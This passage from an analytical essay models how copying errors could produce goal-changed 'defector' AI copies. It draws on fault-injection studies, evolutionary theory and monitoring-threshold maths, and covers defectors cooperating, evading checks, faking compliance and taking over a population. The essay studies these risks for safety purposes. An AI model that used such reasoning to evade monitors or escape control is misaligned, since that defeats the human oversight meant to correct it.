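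The computer that checks the hash can fail too. Suppose it wrongly reports a match once in 10¹⁵ comparisons. In the calculation above, about 4 × 10¹⁹ corrupt copies would then get through, however long the hash was. If three independent machines all had to approve each copy, the expected number would fall to 4 × 10⁻¹¹. But if one in a thousand of these failures had a cause that affected all three machines, such as a bug in their common software, about 4 × 10¹⁶ would get through. I made up these failure rates for illustration, but adding more machines of the same kind would not prevent the failures they all share.

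Hardware errors are not fully independent. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that in simulations of faults in a GPU's logic gates, single-bit flips were a minority and the errors formed regular spatial patterns. This is a problem for memory codes designed to handle one or two wrong bits. Repeating a calculation on the same faulty chip may also repeat the mistake, so results have to be compared across different chips. Forethought assumes independence only for small hardware errors and relies on copies in distant places to survive larger accidents. A software fault present everywhere would defeat both methods.

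Corruption can also happen during training, before there is a finished file to hash. Thousands of machines repeatedly calculate and share gradients, which determine how to adjust the model's weights. Meta explains that one machine's corrupted gradient can spread through the cluster and be treated as correct, and that engineers may need weeks or months to notice the effects. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) note in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that such corruption can resemble harmless numerical noise or make training diverge.

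If an error of this kind changed the goal, every copy would have the change from the first day, so the change would not need to escape chance loss or have any advantage to take over. Hashing would then be just as effective at protecting the wrong goal.

### Do correct bits guarantee correct behaviour?

Sceptics argue that error correction works at the wrong level. Redundant storage can correct flipped bits and checksums can detect damaged packets, but neither can show whether a neural network is behaving as its builders intended. Each higher level needs a new definition of an error, and each definition is more ambiguous than the last. The sceptics add that tracing all of a program's effects on the world takes far more computation than running it, and that harmful effects could spread before a monitor finished.

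I think this is right about behaviour in general, but it is a weak objection to using error correction against copying errors. Checking that two files are identical doesn't require a definition of good behaviour. If two copies have the same weights, receive the same inputs and perform the same operations in the same order, working hardware gives identical outputs. Zheng and colleagues achieved this reproducibility in large training runs with less than a 0.01 percent difference in the time per step. An exact copy will therefore behave as well as the original would have in the same situation, even if nobody can predict that behaviour.

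The sceptics have a stronger case once copies start learning, because an AI system's values may not be cleanly separate from what it learns. Forethought's proposed remedies include resetting systems to a tested state and asking a fresh copy of the original to judge difficult decisions. Unlike correcting bits, these remedies address changes that happen while the hardware works perfectly.

Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, accepts that digital error correction could preserve values for a very long time and worries that it would make a bad regime permanent. It suggests, among other things, deliberately adding random noise to such a system's weights. Both sides could therefore agree that engineers can make the hardware contribution to u extremely small, but they disagree about how much of the total risk comes from hardware.

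### Two ways of making copies

How much hardware errors contribute depends on which file the next generation is copied from. If operators start every copy from a hashed master file, a damaged file matters only if it passes the check and then serves as a source for further copies. The rate of inherited errors is then limited by how often the checking system fails, and there are no measurements of that rate for a well-designed system.

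The error rate is much higher if each copy passes on its own running state. Suppose a copy occupies one GPU for a day. Without checks on the computation, the working figure gives about one silent error per 100,000 copyings, or ten million a day among a trillion copies. Continuous checking would reduce this a lot. After Lei and colleagues deployed their system, other methods found only one further incident in the 35 million GPU-hours. That is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU per day, although it cannot include errors that every method missed.

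At that rate, 700,000 copies a day would have an unnoticed error. Many of these errors would affect only a temporary result, so successors would not inherit them. Even if successors inherited all of them, about one error in 700 would have to produce a defector for u to reach one in a billion.

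## What does random damage do to a neural network?

How an error affects a network determines whether as many as one unnoticed error in 700 could produce a defector.

Biologists answer the same question about genes with a distribution of mutational effects, which gives the shares of new mutations that are lethal, harmful, neutral or beneficial. For dengue virus, *Principles of dengue virus evolvability derived from genotype-fitness maps* classifies 8–12 percent of mutations as lethal, 25–28 percent as harmful and 0.5–1.5 percent as beneficial. The remaining 60 percent or so look neutral.

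Damage to a network can produce gibberish, reduce its skill or have no visible effect. It could also leave the network working but with a different goal, and only this outcome produces defectors. Biologists classify a mutation as beneficial or harmful by how many successors its carriers leave. By that measure, a change of goal is beneficial if the defector spreads, however bad that is for its builders, and harmful if policing catches the defector.

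The shares have to come from all damaged networks, including the ones that no longer work. *Inferring the distributions of fitness effects and proportions of strongly deleterious mutations* (Charmouh, Bocedi and Hartfield, 2023) explains that genetic samples contain little information about strongly harmful mutations, because most of their carriers have disappeared. Operators who looked only at copies still running would likewise learn little about the most harmful damage. Engineers can avoid this problem by damaging networks on purpose and recording every result.

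### One flipped bit

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

Here is what one flip does to a weight of 0.5:

| Bit flipped | Stored bits | New value |
|---|---|---|
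| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Sign | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| First fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Last exponent bit | 0 01111111 0000000 | 1 |
| First exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much flipping a single bit changes a number. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by at most half its size, and flipping the sign bit changes it by exactly twice its size. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the number by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on up to 2¹²⁸ for the first exponent bit. Division is fairly safe because it only moves the number towards zero. But the first exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes most weights, so flipping it usually multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

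A network adds up thousands of products at each step, and a number near 10³⁸ swamps every sum it enters. The older float16 format has only five exponent bits, so the worst flip multiplies a weight by 65,536. Integer formats have no exponent. These differences fit the results of Huang, Di and Li (2026), who found in *Not All Errors Are Equal* that models recover from flips best with integers, next best with float16 and worst with bfloat16.

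### Experiments with random faults

Huang and colleagues tested three language models with about 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 tasks in float16, flipping one random bit per run. Some flips hit a weight and others hit an intermediate result. Average accuracy usually fell by one or two percentage points, and by about five in the worst case. Microsoft's Phi model averaged 65.5 percent without faults, 64.0 percent with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9 percent with two in the same weight.

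Nearly all of this loss may come from one bit position. When every flip hit the first exponent bit, Phi's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions dropped from 84 to 63 percent. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so that bit alone would lower accuracy by 1.3 points on average. Random flips at the same stage of the computation lowered it by the same amount.

Ko and colleagues counted how often a small Llama model collapsed completely. When they flipped an average of 1.5 first exponent bits per run, 10 runs in 100 fell to nearly the level of random guessing. At an average of 0.15 flips, one run in 100 did. Both results imply that about 7 percent of these flips are fatal, or one random flip in roughly 200 if the other bits do little. Flips in sign or fraction bits had no significant effect until there were about 1.5 million of them. (Most of the flips hit intermediate results, which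 far outnumber the weights, so the rate for weights alone could be different.)

A third experiment, in *Rotated Robustness* (2026), used a much smaller model with 8-bit integer weights. It took about 200,000 flips per run to make 5 percent of the runs collapse, although in some of those runs one flip alone was enough to cause the collapse.

| Experiment | Model and number format | Random flips per run | Effect |
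|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Phi, DeepSeek and Gemma, float16 | 1 | Accuracy down by up to 5 points |
| Ko and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, bfloat16 | About 1.5, all in the first exponent bit | 10 of 100 runs collapsed |
| *Rotated Robustness* | OPT-125M, 8-bit integers | About 200,000 | 26 of 500 runs collapsed |

Faults during training follow the same pattern. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults while training a model with 60 million weights, only those in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Some of these faults turned the results into invalid numbers.

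One reason most faults do so little is that later layers partly correct them. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy held up when they put a fault in an early or middle layer, but fell when they put it in one of the last three or four, which have few layers after them to correct it.

The researchers also noticed that, after a fault, the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data. They don't report how often this happened, and a change of language is not a change of goal. Still, it suggests that damage can switch a network from one learned behaviour to another without breaking it.

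### A few weights matter far more than the rest

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), by Yu and colleagues, found that removing a single "super weight" could ruin a model's ability to produce text. A follow-up, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), confirmed that super weights are critical in two OLMo models. In other models, removing the largest weights had no effect, so size alone does not identify a super weight. It is unclear how many modern models have super weights.

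These weights add little to the risk from random errors. If a model has ten of them among seven billion, about one in 700 million random flips would hit one. A hit would usually break the copy, making it the equivalent of a lethal mutation.

### Is a restraint easier to lose than a goal is to gain?

Bostrom's nanobots became dangerous just by losing a stop rule. The closest thing to a stop rule in today's language models is their trained habit of refusing harmful requests. If random damage removed this habit before it removed general skill, the model would still be capable but would lack one of its restraints.

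Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested this by adding random noise to all the weights of four open models and giving them 80 harmful requests. Refusal rates held steady up to a certain noise level and then dropped abruptly, while general skill declined gradually from the start. The models could still write fluently after they stopped refusing. However, the researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a fluent but useless answer would have counted as unsafe.

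Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared how much noise refusals and particular skills could withstand. In a Llama and a Qwen model, refusals survived about as much noise as basic knowledge did, and coding ability failed sooner than either. In a Mistral model, refusals failed well before basic knowledge. Whether refusals or skills fail first therefore depends on the model, and probably on how its developers trained it.

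Pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a network so that it needs less computation, is a cruder kind of damage. According to *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), removing layers from small models reduced the share of unsafe requests they refused in every model family tested, from 66–97 percent to 29–51 percent. Further training does not necessarily restore the refusals. One pruned Qwen model, retrained without any safety examples, refused half of the unsafe requests, compared with 97 percent before pruning.

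A model can therefore lose a restraint and still work. But in these experiments that took removing whole layers or changing every weight at once, far more damage than one flipped bit. A model that has stopped refusing mostly just does what its users ask, so it is not yet a defector. It would be one if it had lost a rule such as a ban on making unauthorised copies, but none of these experiments tested that kind of rule.

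### Why trained changes are different

Small changes to the weights can alter behaviour broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues moved the weights of a Qwen model, which has about seven billion of them, in the direction that this training data favours. The model's refusals soon failed, but its general knowledge held up as well as when they moved the weights in the direction of secure code.

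A capable model that behaves worse therefore exists close to the original. Random errors are still very unlikely to produce it because, unlike training, they aren't guided by a calculation of which direction changes the behaviour fastest.

Chen and colleagues give distances that show the size of this difference. The Qwen model tolerated random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 per weight, which moves the weights by a total distance of

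0.003 × √(7 × 10⁹) ≈ 251

Three short training runs moved the weights by only 0.07 to 3.1, while the noise moves them by 251 in total. But the noise is spread over seven billion independent directions, so it typically moves the weights by about 0.003 along any one of them. To move the weights as far as the shortest training run did, in the same direction, the noise would have to produce a deviation of nearly 24 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻¹²⁰. Many other directions might have a similar effect, which would raise the probability, but nobody knows how many there are.

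This calculation applies to noise spread evenly over the weights. There is no comparable estimate for a flipped exponent bit, which changes one weight by a very large amount.

### Searching for useful accidents

Some evidence suggests that useful alternatives to a trained network are common among networks with slightly different weights. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of Qwen models of several sizes and measured how often a task score improved. The share that improved rose with model size. Most of the improved models were better at one task and worse at others. If this is right, larger models have more nearby variants that work differently, and random damage might be more likely to produce one.

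Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, doubt this interpretation. They left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the model's output scores. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as adding noise to the weights. The improvement may therefore come from trying many variants and keeping the best. If so, it is weak evidence about what is near the original weights.

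A more direct test is whether noise can give a model a new character. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) first shows that a simple change is often enough to produce a new behaviour. Adding one fixed set of numbers to each layer, the same for every input, worked about as well as a standard fine-tuning method. This makes it seem more plausible that random damage could produce a new behaviour, because the damage would not have to build it from nothing.

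They then looked for such accidents by making 300 noisy versions of each of 18 models at each of several noise levels and testing them for nine behaviours. A version counted as a success if it stayed fluent and scored at least 0.10 higher on the behaviour than the original. They found successes for 12 of the 162 pairs of model and behaviour, all involving simple habits such as copying the input or writing in bullet points. No noisy version started answering in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic, although deliberate training could produce all three.

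Counting only one noise level per model, that makes 5,400 damaged models without a pirate among them. Random noise of this kind would then produce a pirate less than about once in 1,800 tries on average. (This is approximate, because the researchers fully tested only the best 20 of each 300.)

A pirate is one particular character, while a defector could have any of many goals, so random damage should be more likely to produce some defector than any specific one. But a defector has to pursue its goal competently over a whole task, which is much harder than talking slightly more like a pirate.

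### How an experiment could limit the risk

Nobody has measured what share of random errors produce a competent defector, and even the share that cause ordinary harm has received little study. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) notes that earlier fault studies of language models reported overall error rates or how often the output changed, but not what fraction of the changes were harmful.

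An experiment could at least put an upper limit on the share of defectors:

1. Give a model long tasks and a rule that the undamaged version reliably follows.
2. Damage many copies at random, using realistic errors. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) does this for faults during training, with error patterns derived from faults that escape a chip's own checks, because one faulty circuit can corrupt many related numbers.
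3. Set aside the copies that no longer work, but keep them in the total.
4. Test the others repeatedly, to separate copies that consistently work against the rule from those that just make mistakes.

If the true share of defectors is q, the chance of finding none in n trials is about e^(−qn), which falls to 5 percent when qn is 3. Finding no defectors in n trials therefore shows, with 95 percent confidence, that q is below 3/n. Ruling out a share of one in 700 at that confidence would take about 2,100 trials with no defectors.

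A larger test is feasible, since Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples to measure how much noise a model tolerates. If 100,000 damaged copies included no defectors, q would be below 3 in 100,000. With continuous checking, which left about 7 × 10⁻⁷ unnoticed errors per copy per day, the mutation rate u would be below about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. That is about 50 times lower than in the running example, but still allows up to 21 new defectors a day among a trillion copies. The test would also miss any defector whose changed goal affects its behaviour only in situations the tasks don't cover.

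No test of this kind could come near the 3 × 10⁻²⁷ needed to expect no defectors in a trillion years. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion possible single-bit flips. If each of the ten million silent errors a day in an unchecked population flipped a random bit in a weight that successors inherit, it would take about 31 years for the number of errors to equal the number of possible flips. If even one of those flips produced a defector, that flip would probably occur within a century.

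## How many defectors remain when they are always being removed?

Testing cannot rule out defectors, so the builders of a long-lived population would have to keep removing them. If this policing makes s negative, it practically rules out defectors taking over a population of a trillion copies, but some defectors always remain.

### The balance between errors and removal

In the running example, errors add N·u = 1,000 defectors a day. Suppose that policing gives defectors a 10 percent disadvantage, so that 100 of them leave only 90 successors. If there are n defectors today, tomorrow there will be about

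0.9n + 1,000

The number stops changing when the daily loss, 0.1n, equals the 1,000 new arrivals, which happens at n = 10,000. In general, errors raise the defectors' share p by u per generation while removal lowers it by |s|p, so the share settles at

p = u / |s|

Here that is 10⁻⁸, or one copy in 100 million. Biologists call this mutation–selection balance. In organisms with two copies of each gene, a working version can mask a harmful one, which can then become much more common than this. This masking can't happen in an AI copy with one parent and one version of the goal.

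The balance forms quickly. Starting from none, the number of defectors passes 6,500 after ten days and 9,900 after 44. Each new defector and its descendants add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 copy-days on average before the line dies out. Chance typically moves the number by only about 230 either way under Wright–Fisher draws.

*Deleterious passengers in adapting populations* (2014) explains that selection removes a harmful variant over a time inversely proportional to the variant's disadvantage. Weaker policing therefore leaves more defectors, and their number takes longer to level off. With a disadvantage of one in a million, the number approaches a billion over thousands of years. If policing caught every defector before it copied itself, 1,000 new ones would still appear each day.

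In HIV, for example, mutations that make the virus resistant to a drug usually slow its growth in patients who are not taking that drug. *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* (Pennings, 2012) uses a mutation rate of 5 in 100,000 and a 5 percent reduction in growth, which give an average share of one resistant virus in 1,000. A larger viral population contains more resistant viruses, but their average share stays the same. Sensitive tests have found such mutations in up to 40 percent of untreated patients.

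In 1935 Haldane used the balance in reverse, estimating a human mutation rate from how common haemophilia was and how few children affected men had. Operators could estimate u in the same way, by multiplying the share of defectors by their disadvantage. However, they would have to examine about 100 million random copies to expect to find one defector, and the estimate would leave out any defectors they failed to recognise.

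### How much policing is enough?

Suppose that without policing, defectors would multiply 1 + a times as fast as loyal copies, and that policing catches a fraction d of them each generation before they copy themselves. A defector then leaves on average

m = (1 + a)(1 − d)

successors, and s = m − 1. Haldane's equation for the survival chance π of a rare defector's line, which mathematicians call a branching process, then becomes

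1 − π = exp(−mπ)

One solution is always π = 0. As π rises from zero, the left side falls at rate 1, while the right side falls at rate m and then levels off. The two sides can meet again only if the right side falls faster at first, so a line can survive indefinitely only if m is above 1. Defectors therefore shrink when

d > a / (1 + a)

If a is 5 percent, policing has to catch 4.8 percent of defectors a day. If defectors would double each day relative to loyal copies, it has to catch half. If a copy had lost its stop rule, like Bostrom's nanobots, and could make 100 copies of itself a day, policing would have to catch 99 percent.

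Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate how many people to vaccinate, where 1 + a is the number of people each patient would infect if nobody were immune.

With a = 5 percent, small differences in detection around the threshold have very different results in the running example:

| Defectors caught each day | s | Chance that a new line survives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5% | 9.4% | Half the population in about a year |
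| 4.5% | +0.275% | 0.55% | Half the population in about 15 years |
| 4.76% | +0.002% | 0.004% | Half the population in about 1,350 years |
| 4.8% | −0.04% | Practically zero | 2.5 million defectors at any time |
| 5% | −0.25% | Practically zero | 400,000 defectors at any time |
| 14.3% | −10% | Practically zero | 10,000 defectors at any time |

Once s is positive, successful lines start at a rate of about 2Nus per generation, so the average wait is about 1/(2Nus) generations. At a catch rate of 4.5 percent, the wait is just over four hours. It is long enough to protect the population only if errors are extremely rare. If u were 10⁻¹⁸, a new defector would appear about every 2,700 years, and a successful line would take about half a million years to appear.

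A successful line also needs time to grow large enough that bad luck is unlikely to wipe it out. Desai and Fisher's *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection* models this size as about 1/s members, or roughly 360 when s is 0.275 percent. Until it gets there, the line is only slightly more likely to grow than to shrink, and a few unlucky days can end it.

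Policing that barely exceeds the threshold prevents a takeover, but it leaves 40 times as many defectors as policing that catches 14.3 percent. More defectors also means more chances for a further error that helps one of them avoid detection. An experiment with bacteria suggests that partial protection encourages this kind of evasion. Chabas, Lion and colleagues (2018), in *Evolutionary emergence of infectious diseases in heterogeneous host populations*, mixed resistant and vulnerable bacteria in different proportions and infected them with viruses. Viruses that could overcome the resistance emerged most often at intermediate proportions. When few bacteria were resistant, overcoming resistance gave a virus little advantage, and when most were resistant, the viruses multiplied too little to produce many mutants.

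### Larger populations are safer until policing lapses

A defector with a 10 percent disadvantage has about a 1 in 2 billion chance of taking over a population of 100 copies. In a population of a trillion, the chance is about 1 in 10 to the power of 87 billion. But the number of defectors present at any time grows in proportion to the population. With an error rate of one in a billion, a population of 100 would produce a defector about once in 27,000 years, so a lapse in policing that lasted a few years would almost certainly end before one appeared. A population of a trillion would always have about 10,000 defectors that could take advantage of the lapse immediately.

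Pennings describes how quickly this can happen. To protect babies from infection, doctors gave pregnant women with HIV a single dose of the drug nevirapine at the start of labour. The drug stays in the body for only a few viral generations, so most of the resistance that followed probably came from mutants that existed before the dose. Six to eight weeks later, tests found resistance in 39 percent of 952 women. They found it in 22 percent of 888 women when another drug had first reduced the viral population, and in 7.8 percent of 372 when doctors instead added two more drugs during and after labour. None of the 292 women who received both treatments had detectable resistance.

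In Pennings's model, a resistant mutant arises about once every ten generations in an untreated patient. The running example produces 1,000 defectors per generation.

### A lapse of 1,000 days

Suppose that policing normally catches 14.3 percent of defectors a day, which holds their number at 10,000, and then weakens for 1,000 generations, or nearly three years. While defectors are still rare, their number after t days is

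(10,000 + 1,000/s)(1 + s)ᵗ − 1,000/s

The first 10,000 is the existing stock, and the terms with 1,000/s account for new errors. As defectors become common, their growth slows because fewer loyal copies remain to be replaced. The results after 1,000 days are:

| Defectors caught each day during the lapse | s | Defectors at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0 | 1 million |
| 3.8% | +1% | 2.3 billion, or 0.2% of copies |
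| 2.9% | +2% | 960 billion, or 96% of copies |
| 0 | +5% | All copies |

If defectors have a 1 percent advantage, normal policing after the lapse would cut their number to about 20,000 in four months. If they have a 2 percent advantage, recovery depends on whether policing still works when nearly every copy is a defector. With no policing, defectors reach half the population in just under a year, and by day 1,000 there are probably no loyal copies left to rebuild the population.

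The length of a single lapse matters more than the total time without policing. After 100 days without policing, there would be about 3.9 million defectors, and another 100 days of normal policing would bring them back to almost exactly 10,000. Ten such lapses, each followed by the same recovery period, would cause no lasting increase in defectors, although they add up to the same 1,000 days.

The strength of policing before the lapse also matters, because it determines how many defectors exist when the lapse begins. If their usual disadvantage had been only one in a million, there would be a billion of them at the start. A 1 percent advantage would then carry them to half the population in about 700 days, instead of leaving them at 0.2 percent after 1,000 days. *Soft sweeps* (2005) reports a similar effect in theory, that variants with weak advantages are much more likely to take over if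 they are already present when conditions change.

Operators might not notice a lapse in policing for a long time, because only about one copy in 250,000 would be a defector on day 100. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, found a comparable delay when they simulated AI populations after humans had stopped controlling which systems could multiply. In all three of their cases, an average of at least 87 percent of behaviour still benefited humans over the first 50 AI generations. The figure would eventually settle between 20 and 48 percent, but the populations typically took 600 to 2,200 generations to get close.

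### What if defectors do not act alone?

The branching process assumes that each defector's fate is independent of the others'. *Evolutionary Invasion and Escape in the Presence of Deleterious Mutations* justifies this assumption for microbes and cancer cells by pointing out that they interact very little when there are few of them. The assumption is harder to justify for AI copies on a shared network, where 10,000 defectors among a trillion copies might still find each other.

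Suppose defectors help each other avoid removal, and every 10,000 of them reduce the 10 percent disadvantage by a fixed amount. If that amount is just under 2.5 percentage points, their number settles near 20,000. If it is more than 2.5 points, there is no balance, and defectors multiply until they take over. A population ten times as large would have ten times as many new defectors, so they could take over with about a tenth as much help from each. Cooperation among defectors could therefore remove the safety that a large population otherwise has.

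Detection may not be independent either. Suppose that policing covers some machines completely and ignores the others. If new copies land on machines at random, covering 4.8 percent of machines is enough when a is 5 percent. The model of Chabas and colleagues includes a chance φ that a virus lands on the same type of host it came from, which changes the threshold to

a / ((1 + a)(1 − φ))

If nine in ten of a defector's successors stay on the same type of machine, policing has to cover 48 percent of machines.

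Dependence can also help the operators. If they keep records of which copy made which, catching one defector can expose its whole line. Even with a 0.1 percent chance of catching each defector each day, they would catch some member of the line after about 1,000 copy-days on average. A line growing steadily at 5 percent a day would have only about 50 members by then. The operators could therefore expose the line with a daily detection rate well below the 4.8 percent threshold.

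Tracing fails against defectors that the checks never catch. Suppose that one new defector in 1,000 is undetectable, while policing catches the others at the usual rate. The average catch rate among new defectors would still be about 14.3 percent, three times the threshold. But one undetectable defector would appear each day, and a line that will succeed would start about every 11 days. Undetectable defectors would reach half the population in about 505 days, compared with 363 days with no policing. For most of that time, the number of defectors caught each day would stay about the same, so the operators would have no sign that anything was wrong. An average catch rate is a poor measure of safety because selection favours whichever type the checks miss.

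Stronger penalties do not solve this problem. Lo and Zhao compare four inherited types of AI: one that complies, one that openly serves itself, one that gives up some growth to look compliant, and one that gives up some growth to copy itself outside human control. Humans penalise AIs they judge to be self-serving by reducing how many copies those AIs can make. If humans make no mistakes and no AI can fake or escape, the penalty has to exceed the growth lost by complying, which is the threshold a/(1 + a) in different symbols. In their example with mistakes, complying reduces growth by 10 percent, faking by 15 percent and escaping by 20 percent, and humans misjudge one AI in ten. Compliant AIs then grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 percent. Above that, fakers grow fastest because humans sometimes penalise compliant AIs by mistake but never penalise fakers.

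Mistakes could easily outnumber correct detections in the running example. Policing that catches 14.3 percent of defectors removes about 1,500 a day. If it also wrongly flagged one loyal copy in a million, it would remove a million loyal copies a day.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) found a similar problem with tests. When mutation could produce new beliefs, stronger selection on test results slightly lowered the average true value of the models' beliefs, from −0.058 to −0.083, because the tests also favoured beliefs that only signalled alignment.

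Several different checks should help more than making one check stricter. If a second check also misses one defector in 1,000, but for unrelated reasons, only one in a million evades both. The wait for a successful undetectable line then rises from 11 days to about 29 years. Chabas and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept half of the bacteria resistant but divided that half among one, two, four or eight types of resistance. The more types they used, the less often the viruses evolved to overcome the resistance. For AI copies, the benefit depends on how different the checks are, and two detectors trained on the same examples of defection would probably miss many of the same defectors.

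## Can copying errors destroy a goal even if defectors gain nothing?

The balance between errors and removal, p = u/|s|, fails when errors are frequent enough. If policing gives defectors a 10 percent disadvantage and one copying in ten produces a defector, the formula gives defectors a 100 percent share, and the original goal disappears even though defectors multiply more slowly than loyal copies. In the running example, errors would have to be 100 million times as frequent for this to happen.

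That comparison treats a copy as one unit that either changes or doesn't. A real copy is a file with trillions of bits, and a longer file has more places for errors to occur. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen calculated how long a self-copying sequence can be before copying errors destroy it.

### Eigen's threshold

Eigen wanted to know how much information the first self-copying molecules could have stored. The usual simplified version of his model has three assumptions:

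1. Every sequence has L symbols, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability ε.
2. One sequence, the master, leaves σ times as many copies as any other.
3. All the other sequences copy equally well, and errors practically never turn one of them back into the master.

A copy has no errors with probability Q = (1 − ε)ᴸ, which is close to e^(−εL). If the master makes up a share x of the population, its share in the next generation is

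x′ = σQx / (σx + 1 − x)

The share stops changing when the denominator equals σQ, which gives

x = (σQ − 1) / (σ − 1)

This is positive only if σQ is above 1, so the master's advantage has to make up for the offspring it loses to errors. Taking logarithms gives Eigen's error threshold:

ε < ln(σ) / L

If σ is 2, the master makes up 81 percent of the population at an average of 0.1 errors per copy, 41 percent at 0.35 and 0.3 percent at 0.69, and it disappears just above that. Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster called the master and the cloud of mutants around it a quasispecies. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, shows that a quasispecies is the same thing as mutation–selection balance, which a separate school of researchers developed.

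A model with a trillion 16-bit weights has L = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. With σ = 2, the maximum tolerable error rate is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ per bit per copying. The CERN study found one storage error per 190 terabytes, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per bit if each error changed a single bit. Even without error checking, that rate would be about 65 times lower than the maximum. A 32-bit checksum would reduce the rate of undetected errors to roughly 10⁻²⁵ per bit.

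Copies that pass on their running state are also well within the limit. A model of this size needs about 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. If there is one silent error per 100,000 GPU-days and the model is copied daily, about one copying in 4,000 would contain an error. The threshold with σ = 2 allows errors in half of all copyings.

If unchanged copies do only 0.1 percent better than changed ones, the threshold drops to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ per bit. Storage at CERN's error rate would then no longer preserve the exact original.

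However, most changes to the exact original do no harm. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain that if many sequences behave the same way, errors that turn one into another don't count, which makes the effective error rate lower than the raw one. The fault tests by Ko and colleagues implied that roughly one random bit flip in 200 ruins a small Llama model. If the same were true of a trillion-weight model and the other flips did nothing, the relevant L would be 8 × 10¹⁰, and the threshold would rise 200-fold, to about 9 × 10⁻¹² per bit when σ is 2. Unchecked storage would then be accurate enough even with a 0.1 percent advantage. This estimate could be too generous over long periods, because changes that are harmless one at a time may do damage once enough have built up.

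### How far the formula can be trusted

The threshold depends on how well each possible sequence copies itself, which biologists call the fitness landscape. In Eigen's simplified landscape, one sequence copies itself best and all the others copy themselves equally well at a lower rate, so every mutant can still multiply. Wilke cites a proof by Wagner and Krall that there is no threshold if some mutants cannot multiply at all. Errors then turn many copies into mutants that cannot multiply and so cannot compete with the master sequence.

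This can't hold for every model, because Bull and colleagues describe one that has both lethal mutations and a threshold. In their model, type 1 leaves w₁ successors, of which errors turn a fraction μ₁ into the inferior type 2. Type 2 leaves w₂ successors, of which errors kill a fraction μ₂. Type 1 disappears when

w₁(1 − μ₁) < w₂(1 − μ₂)

The outcome therefore depends on whether the original loses a larger share of its successors to errors than its rivals do. A bit whose change would kill any copy costs both sides the same share, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If operators never copy a broken model, the relevant L shrinks further, to the bits whose change leaves a working copy without the original's advantage.

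Population size has little effect on where the threshold lies, according to Wilke. Bull and colleagues add that the threshold is less sharp in a finite population, and that the theory applies only when errors produce many mutants per generation. The running example, with 1,000 new defectors a day, meets that condition. Above the threshold, the classical model predicts that the population spreads evenly over all possible sequences. No real population is large enough for that, so *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* interprets the prediction to mean that the population drifts from one set of sequences to another.

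A more serious problem for AI copies is that the standard solution assumes each type's copying rate doesn't depend on how common that type is. If loyal copies do the policing, policing weakens as their number falls. Suppose the defectors' disadvantage is 10 percent when almost every copy is loyal, and shrinks in proportion to the loyal share, p. At the balance point, the error rate u then equals 0.1 × p(1 − p), which is at most 2.5 percent. This limit is a quarter of what it would be with constant policing, and the collapse begins while half the copies are still loyal.

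### Survival of the flattest

When mutants differ in how well they copy, a high error rate can favour a slow copier whose mutants do almost as well as it does. Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001), in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates*, tested this with self-copying computer programs. They evolved 40 pairs of populations, with one population in each pair mutating at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the low-mutation population produced a program that copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the program from the high-mutation population. When the two programs in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the slower one always won once the rate was high enough. This effect is called survival of the flattest, because the winners sit on lower but flatter parts of the fitness landscape.

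Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the loss of a goal through copying errors. Each version is a point in d-dimensional space, and fitness is a bell curve with height f and width w. Errors move each new copy by a random amount with standard deviation m in every dimension.

To derive the formula, measure distances in units of w, write ν = (m/w)², and suppose that the population is also a bell curve, with variance V in each dimension. Selection favours copies near the peak and reduces the variance to V/(1 + V). Errors then add ν. The spread is stable when

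V = V/(1 + V) + ν, so V = (ν + √(ν² + 4ν)) / 2

and the population's average copying rate is

λ = f / (1 + V)^(d/2)

For small errors this is close to f · e^(−dm/2w). In ten dimensions, a narrow peak with height 2 and width 1 wins against a broad peak with height 1.5 and width 4 until m reaches about 0.08. Above that, the broad peak wins.

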